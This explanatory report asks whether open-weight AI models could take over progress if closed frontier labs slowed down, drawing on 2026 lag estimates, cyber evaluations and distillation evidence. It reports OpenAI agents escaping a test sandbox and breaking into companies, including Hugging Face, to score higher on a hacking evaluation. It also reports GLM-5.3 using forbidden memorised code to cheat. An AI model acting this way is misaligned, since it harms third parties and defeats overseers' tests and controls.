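# Could open-weight AI models replace slowed closed frontier development?

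## Open weights, closed labs and the question of substitution

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's products or programming interface. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. In recent years closed models have set the frontier, and the best open models have trailed by some months.

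During 2026 the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their own training for safety reasons, and more than a thousand employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to prepare for a wider slowdown. A slowdown gains time only if nobody else makes the advances that the slowed companies would have made. Open labs, which release the weights of their strongest or near-strongest models, are obvious candidates to make them. Nobody can recall the models they have already released. How far these labs could advance depends on what they can build themselves and what they have so far taken from the closed labs ahead of them.

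### What a lab gives away with the weights

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers in its neural network that determine its output for a given input. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, and training is the search for good values. Developers measure this work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and call the total "training compute".

In pretraining, the first stage, the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text, but is a poor assistant because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

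Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, though more computing power in pretraining still helps. This matters for open weights because anyone who has a base model can post-train it again without paying for the pretraining.

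Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and fine-tunes a weaker model on the answers. This takes far less compute than training from scratch. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that distillation lets Chinese labs build much better models than their chip supply would ordinarily allow.

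Many large open models use a mixture-of-experts design. Much of the network is divided into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters might use forty billion per token, so it needs roughly as much computation as a forty-billion-parameter model. But the machine still has to hold all trillion in memory, so even though the weights are open, running the model often requires a rack of expensive chips.

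Someone who has the weights can run the model, study its behaviour and train it further, but cannot retrace how the developer made it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, therefore reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. The Olmo models, which Lambert helped build at the research institute Ai2, meet this definition, as does Marin, from the organisation Open Athena. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because much, but not all, of their data is public. Most of the strong open models are open-weight only, and some attach conditions even to the weights. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, but Moonshot requires a separate agreement from large businesses that sell access to Kimi K3. A lab that wants to surpass a downloaded model has to find or reinvent the parts of the training process that the developer did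 not release.

### Open releases from Llama to Beam

Meta began the current line of open-weight models with LLaMA in February 2023 and was still the leading American supplier when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 that December and R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in January 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its competitor Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. The American company Reflection released Beam in October.

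Open-weight releases now come mostly from Chinese companies, which made ten of the eleven in Lambert's timeline from DeepSeek V3 to GLM-5.3. The exception is gpt-oss. Kimi K3 caused the most alarm in the United States because it approached the performance of frontier American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

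An open lab is one whose policy is to release the weights of its strongest models, and that policy can change. Moonshot and Zhipu currently qualify. OpenAI does not, because it released gpt-oss but kept its strongest models closed.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. That condition makes sense only if a competitor would carry on where Anthropic stopped, which is the substitution problem from a single firm's perspective.

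In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents broke into at least two companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. One was Hugging Face, where developers share open models. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to harden its systems.

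On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote of "the option to buy time" (Reece 2026) and did not ask for an immediate slowdown. A day later, the commentator thezvi counted 1,224 signatories and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

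Another letter, organised by Microsoft, had appeared four days earlier to defend open-weight models against possible federal restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies as signatories. OpenAI signed later and so backed both letters, but Anthropic did not sign the Microsoft one. The two requests fit together awkwardly, because a government that granted both could end up able to slow the closed labs but committed to leaving the open ones alone.

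The first slowdown to affect a named product came in August. OpenAI said on the 7th that Astra, its next flagship, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On the 18th it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then the two-week halt was over, but the company was still holding back the biggest training run it had ever planned, as ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reported. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later.

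In September the argument for going slower came from a chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- independent evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company
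- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments

He added that pacing did not mean halting training. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Donald Trump refused, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

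Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further on 30 November. He still rejected a full pause, but he outlined a federal law that would, among other things, limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that Amodei said he would extend if safety work fell short. UA.News reported that smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research into greater capabilities, and Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before any company uses a significantly more powerful model to improve the next.

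It is hard to establish how much this slowed anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check the new one. The company had already listed the delay among the risk factors in its stock-market prospectus of 26 October. The critic concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk and believes that something was delayed. Meanwhile, new Claude models went on sale in September and November. Anthropic was also slowing from a fast pace. WPXI reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

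The 2026 delays were short, though Amodei defended six weeks as substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On his figures, six weeks is about a ninth of a twelve-month lead and nearly a quarter of a six-month one. But in September he had written of the good that "an extra year or two" could do, and a slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead. Followers would have time to reach the frontier as it stood when the slowdown began, and then decide what to do next. Whether open-weight models could replace closed ones therefore hardly matters for delays like those of 2026, but it decides whether the longer slowdown Amodei hoped for would work.

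### Three claims about substitution

A slowdown here is any voluntary or legal measure that makes closed frontier labs train, research or release more slowly than they could. Substitution means open development makes the progress that the slowdown prevents. It is partial if open models reach the frontier as it stood before the slowdown, and full if they then advance it at the earlier pace. People who argue about substitution often treat three different claims as one.

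**Open models will reach today's frontier anyway.** Almost everyone in the debate accepts some version of this, including people who want a slowdown. In a July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei granted that distillation can bring Chinese labs within a few months of the American frontier. For the claim to hold, open labs need enough compute and skill to reproduce results that others have already achieved. They also need either continued access to the outputs of closed models or methods that work without them.

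**Open models will keep moving the frontier, but more slowly.** People who credit open labs with real research of their own would naturally hold this view, and Lambert's argument that openness is the foundation of scientific progress supports it. For the view to be right, open labs would have to find methods that nobody ahead of them has tested, and somebody would have to pay for the experiments that fail. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi raises a doubt on this point. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the worry is that China would go on to push the frontier a lot.

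People who think any slowdown would help China come closest to assuming that **open models will move the frontier as fast as the closed labs did**. To do that, open developers would need about as much compute, money and research talent as the closed labs, and AI systems as useful for AI research as the ones those labs keep for themselves. In a scenario for 2028, Anthropic describes Chinese firms catching up and even overtaking if the US government leaves open the loopholes that give them access to American computing power.

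Much of this argument is about China, which is a separate issue from open weights. A Chinese lab could reach the frontier and keep its model private, and Amodei worries most about a model trained in secret for the army. In that case the slowdown would have failed, but open models would not have replaced closed ones. An American open lab such as Reflection could provide a substitute without any Chinese involvement.

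Amodei's strongest reason for doubting that followers can take the lead is hardware. In the July statement he wrote that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because capability grows with compute. This assumes that American labs use the chips they have. If they hold back for long enough, a lab with fewer chips can still pass them, and how long that takes depends first on how far behind it starts.

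## How far open models trail the closed frontier

Published estimates of the lag range from about six weeks to ten months. Some of the spread reflects real differences between kinds of task, but more of it comes from the choice of tests and the definition of catching up.

### Counting the months

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks when it came out 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. Measured back from January, this gap is how long closed models had already had R1's abilities, which is what people usually mean by a lag. Measured ahead from September, it is how long open developers would need to reach the closed frontier of that day. The forward-looking gap matters more to anyone planning a slowdown, but it is a forecast until the open model arrives. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes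 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this forecast depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development.

The backward-looking lag also doesn't reflect the size of recent jumps. It measures the time since a closed model first passed the level of today's best open model, regardless of how far that model surpassed it.

To say that one model has reached another's level, an evaluator needs a common scale, because models beat each other on different tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this purpose. It borrows from item response theory, a statistical method for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has one ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

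score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how sharply the score rises as ability increases. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, a model with an ability of 158 should score 69% if the slope is 0.1 and 92% if it is 0.3. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Models therefore don't all have to take the same tests, and a given score on a hard benchmark is evidence of more ability than the same score on an easy one. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch anchors them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

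A single number has a price. A model that is excellent at code and poor at mathematics gets a middling ability, which describes neither.

### Three months, four months or six

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). The average gap on its Epoch Capabilities Index was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Epoch rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

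Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by four months and 8 points (interval 7 to 11) from January to May 2026. Epoch calls this gap slightly larger than before. But four months is well inside the earlier interval, and Epoch had changed its method from averaging over capability levels to averaging over days. These figures are therefore weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

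The four-month lag and the eight-point gap seem inconsistent. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an eight-point gain takes nearly seven months.

A lenient rule for ties explains this. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch resamples its data many times and refits the index each time. If an open model scores higher than an older closed model in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch treats the two as level, so an open model can count as having caught up even if it is probably worse.

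Kimi K2.6 shows how much the measured lag can depend on the rule for counting a match. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gave it 151.6 points. The closed frontier first passed that score on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, so the lag is five months under a strict comparison. But the interval around K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, so under the lenient rule it can also tie with stronger models released later, which would shorten the lag. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six. Six months is the better figure for judging substitution, because an open model that probably still trails a closed one has probably not replaced it.

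Epoch AI's average gap of seven months between the United States and China is sometimes quoted as an estimate of the open lag, but it compares the two countries' best models whatever their licences. It counts Llama as American and closed
models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as Chinese. The average goes back to 2023, so it includes the 14 months before a Chinese model passed GPT-4, and it treats two models as equal only if they are within one point of each other. The two comparisons have become much alike, because nearly all leading Chinese models are now open and the leading American ones are closed. Still, subtracting the four-month open lag from the seven-month gap does not show that Chinese labs trail other open labs by three months.

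### Tests that developers can see

All of these figures rely heavily on public benchmarks, whose questions developers can study and train towards. In the first half of 2026, open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. This calculation counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each of a series of score levels on a benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. It doesn't use the ECI.

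The most likely reason for the difference is that open labs tune their models more aggressively to public tests, which Epoch lists among the reasons its own estimate may be too low. But the figure from private tests could be somewhat too high. To keep the questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, where small faults in the setup can lower the scores. Closed labs have also had access to some private tests, as OpenAI has to FrontierMath, and this may have helped closed models reach each level sooner.

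A test of GLM-5.3 by Irregular, an AI security evaluation company, shows how prior exposure can raise a score. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some runs this code supplied an early clue, and in others it supported something the model had already found. The model repeatedly output memorised code even when Irregular forbade it. But Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so the finding is a good reason to distrust the absolute scores but much weaker evidence that open models gain more from memory than closed ones.

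The choice of tests even changes the direction of the trend. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found nearly the reverse using the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On that index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3, less than four weeks before R1, and then shrank. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. The two results can both be right about that winter, because R1 was a real advance on V3, but they conflict for the whole period since. The early Artificial Analysis figures are noisy because they apply today's hard benchmarks to old models, but that doesn't explain the conflict over 2026.

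### Hacking

Governments have measured open models' lag in hacking with special care because it is roughly how long defenders have before anyone can download the attacker's tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of this lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. The analysis reports two kinds of test.

One test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before, at all four levels of difficulty. The other test was a simulated company network in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as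 far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks, and because a stall could come from either weak hacking skills or weak long-term planning.

AISI estimates that open models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. It warned that this range was not a prediction of whether open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen.

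In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a longer estimate. It reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber version of the ECI, scored where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. The longer gap could be because open labs had not yet reproduced the April jump, but the two organisations used different tests and models, so the change may mean nothing. Irregular's tests point the same way. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, and Help Net Security reports that closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

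The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it was released, though it was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI didn't express this gap in months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months in an unrelated skill, reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

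### Kimi K3 on three scales

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day people were arguing that open models had caught up. Moonshot chose to publish results on 35 benchmarks, comparing K3 with three rivals that were less than two months old. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

scaling01 looked at what the 35 benchmarks contained. Twelve tested vision and another twelve tested agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. Moonshot included no test of long documents, nothing on hacking, biology or chemistry, and no serious mathematics. The results support the claim that K3 was about as good at coding as the American frontier. They cannot support a claim about general capability, and even on Moonshot's own selection K3 lost to Fable 5 on most tests.

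The Artificial Analysis index ranked K3 third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's score fell between those of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which implies a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index, and Artificial Analysis chooses that weighting itself. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems fair.

Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 fitted a preliminary score of 155.5 from the first results that Epoch and Moonshot had released. That score put K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (released 5 February) and GPT-5.4 (5 March), a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fitting smooth trend lines to the American and Chinese frontiers gave a lag of 6.1 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

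The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is less precise than it looks. K3's score has a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's scores from May, the low end is about level with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the high end is level with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so the true lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months. Even so, the same writer applied the same kind of calculation to the same model and got a lag three times as long from one index as from the other.

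K3's gap is larger when measured forward, as the time needed to reach the closed frontier. scaling01 took Mythos Preview as that frontier and estimated its ECI at 161, converting the score from Anthropic's own version of the index. If Moonshot and Zhipu keep improving at their recent rates, each will reach 161 in late December 2026, 8.6 to 8.8 months after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April. The trend line for the Chinese frontier as a whole reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. The forward gap exceeds the lag because Anthropic had recently been improving by about 25 points a year, compared with 14 for Moonshot and 16 for Zhipu. These dates are extrapolated from a few data points from a period when every open lab trailed a stronger closed model.

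### Whether an open model has ever led

Open models have matched or beaten the closed frontier on some single tasks. K3 took first place in WebDev Arena, where models compete to design attractive web pages. It also tied with Fable 5 for first on KernelBench, a test of writing GPU kernels, the small programs that run mathematical operations efficiently on AI chips. Researchers need good kernels to test new ideas at a reasonable speed, so this result is directly relevant to whether an open model could help advance AI. A month earlier, GLM-5.2 led all models on PostTrainBench, a test of long-running coding work, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

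GLM-5.3 shows that a win on one benchmark may not carry over to a related one. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed them both on ExploitBench, where the model has to work out a functioning attack. A lab that is a few months behind overall can win on a task it has trained for, and with several open labs and dozens of benchmarks, at least one open model will usually lead on something.

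No open model has clearly led on the ECI. Llama 3.1-405B came closest in the summer of 2024, when it scored 128 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, a difference too small for Epoch to distinguish from noise. The research firm SemiAnalysis did put an open model first on a broader measure, a composite of tests for agents on which K3 scores higher than Fable 5 (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). The analysts say they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic's tools are better and largely because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real tasks.

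### Who opens each era

Cloutier and colleagues reject the idea of one continuous lag. They argue that benchmarks become less useful over time because labs train for them until every good model scores near the top. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose tests that defined each one, and give each model a composite score relative to the best result of its era. In their account, a closed lab starts each era with a new kind of model, and other labs work out what it did and copy it.

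In the first era, which was about scale, Llama 2 scored 39.9 in 2023 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open model closed that gap until Llama 3.1 in July 2024. OpenAI began the reasoning era with o1-preview that September, and an updated version of R1 matched that model 8.5 months later. The agent era began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed that model 4.8 months later. The analysts conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era.

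The claim that the lag halved is the weakest part of this analysis, because it rests on three cases and depends on which model the lag is measured from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the paper's own agent tests, but the paper starts the era with Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is shorter than the earlier 8.5-month lag but well over half of it. "Catching up" here also means matching the model that began the era, and Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7 by the time Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5.

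The evidence on which labs go first is more robust. Closed labs started all three eras, and open labs then caught up most of the way, helped to an unknown extent by distillation. This strongly supports the claim that open models will reach today's frontier. The next step would be for an open lab to start an era that closed labs have to copy, and there is no example of that in this record.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

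All these comparisons use models that somebody outside the lab can run, but closed labs have better ones internally. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. The public didn't get Fable 5, probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, until June. Cloutier and colleagues point out a similar delay earlier, when OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it.

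These hidden months add to an open model's backward-looking lag only when the closed model it matches was held back before release. If OpenAI had GPT-5.3-Codex ready two months before it went on sale, Kimi K3's true lag was up to two months longer than the release dates suggest, minus however long Moonshot held K3. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in America adds about one month. Mythos Preview was far above K3, so it doesn't affect K3's backward-looking lag, but it does add to the distance in points and to the forward-looking gap.

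Open developers can also delay a public release, which makes the lag look too long. Axios reported in August that Zhipu at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Dating an open model from the day its weights appear leaves out such a period. Slow or cautious testing has a similar effect. In October 2025 Epoch AI lacked enough results to score gpt-oss-120b and warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

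These corrections are smaller than the ones that lengthen the estimated lag. Strict scoring adds two months to Epoch's figure for early 2026, and the lag on private tests is roughly double the lag on public ones. For general capability in 2026, a lag of half a year or a little more is a reasonable estimate. The figures of one to four months come from lenient criteria for calling a tie or from tests that favour what open labs train for.

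A slowdown would make the gap harder to measure. If closed labs kept training models but stopped releasing them, every chart of released models would show open models catching up, while the real gap stayed the same or grew. scaling01 suspects that something like this explains much of the excitement about K3, because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models when it was released.

### If the leader stopped

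Even a perfect measurement of the lag would not show how fast open labs would progress without closed labs ahead of them. Epoch's figures put open models 8 points behind a frontier that rises 14 points a year. An open lab that relies on closed labs' advances could fit those figures, and so could one that would progress just as fast alone.

Suppose two open developers each trail the closed leader by 8 points while the leader improves by 14 points a year. The first does its own research and improves by 14 points a year whatever the leader does. If the leader stops, the first developer catches up after about seven months and is 6 points ahead after a year. The second only copies the leader, so it improves more slowly as the gap shrinks. To stay 8 points behind while the leader is still improving, it must improve at an annual rate of 1.75 times the gap (14/8). If the leader stops, the gap shrinks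 to 3.3 points after six months and 1.4 after a year. The second developer never fully catches up, so it never advances the frontier.

The two followers look identical until the leader stops, because both trail by seven months and improve at the leader's speed. The rates scaling01 measured for Moonshot and OpenAI are nearly equal, at 13.8 and 14.3 points a year, as we would expect with either follower. Real open labs surely behave partly like each follower.

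The closest thing to a test of whether open models can advance when the closed frontier slows came in 2023 and 2024. Cloutier and colleagues note that the frontier rose little beyond GPT-4 in that period, because OpenAI designed its next models to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. Open labs caught up, first with Llama 3.1 and later with DeepSeek V3, which came within two points of GPT-4o on the SemiAnalysis composite. But the next advance came from OpenAI, which had been working on reasoning all along. It released o1-preview seven weeks after Llama 3.1, so open labs had very little time to show whether they could have advanced the frontier themselves.

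## What open labs gain from closed labs moving first

A lab that trails the frontier saves money because it can train on the leader's outputs (distillation), pursue ideas the leader has shown to work, pick up methods through papers, leaks and new hires, and buy training material after the price has fallen. The newsletter ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind the leader keeps pace with far less effort because there is less wind. Open labs would lose some of these savings if closed labs slowed down. Most of the evidence on how much they would lose concerns distillation.

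### Training on a stronger model's answers

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) traces distillation to a technique that Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In the original technique, a smaller model learned from a larger model's probabilities for every possible output. Outside labs usually see only the text a closed model returns, and most people now call training on that text distillation too.

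CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from an American security think tank, describes labs using a stronger model's replies as new training examples and its chains of reasoning as worked solutions to imitate. A strong model can also clean a dataset by finding duplicates and subtle errors, and it can grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can grade arithmetic, but the grader must be a very capable model when the task is to move a whole codebase to another programming language without breaking it.

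Much of a follower's saving comes from paying only for the finished solution, not for the failed attempts before it. In reinforcement learning, a model may try a hard problem many times before it succeeds, and the lab pays for every try. American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques like reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

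### DeepSeek's experiment on its own model

The most useful public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own reasoning model, R1, by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. Anson Ho's article for Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), gives the scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

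| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student has about a fifth of R1's active parameters. It keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% on AIME and GPQA. The smallest student still does well on MATH, but its GPQA score isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes distillation as a transfer to smaller models "with minimal performance loss". In the table, this is true of the larger students' MATH scores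 but of few other results.

Ho estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. These figures differ so much that it is risky to treat either as the general reduction, so Ho also looks at broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training process, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can make training several times more efficient across a broad range of skills.

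DeepSeek's experiment shows distillation under unusually good conditions, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and had its complete reasoning. The students began as models that Alibaba had already pretrained, so distillation did not avoid the expense of pretraining. None of the students matched R1 on any of the three tests. If small students learn less, a shortage of chips limits what a lab can gain by copying as well as what it can train alone. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes this argument for chip controls in its August 2026 report on automated AI research.

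### What the closed labs allege

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, which it said was targeting coding and tool use. Nathan Lambert, cited by CNAS, estimates that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Ho estimates that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contained about 4 billion tokens, so even Lambert's low estimate is nearly 40 times as much text, though that text was divided among three companies.

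The later figures are larger. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. It attributed over 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. These are Anthropic's own counts of exchanges it judged to be distillation, and it has asked Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. But the company seems to believe its figures, since its new defences might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

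Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when the US Commerce Department raised it in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing concrete, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The same article describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation from American models had spread from research into ordinary industry. The review is evidence that distillation is common, but the documents mostly concern smaller models for particular uses, so they don't show how much distillation contributed to the strongest open models.

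Some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, which may be a sign that they were trained on those models' outputs. Analysts have also compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, and one interpretation is that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, having also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

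Even an exact count of copied tokens would not show their effect on a model. CNAS explains that measuring this effect would require training the same base model twice, once with the copied data and once without. No outsider has the materials to do this, and a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding tests than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because coding is easier to distil or because it is what customers pay for.

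CNAS argues that distillation must be worthwhile because capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would otherwise be making "a remarkable strategic error" by doing it. This is persuasive evidence of some benefit, but the benefit could be modest, because collecting a closed model's answers costs much less than training a frontier model.

### Knowing what works

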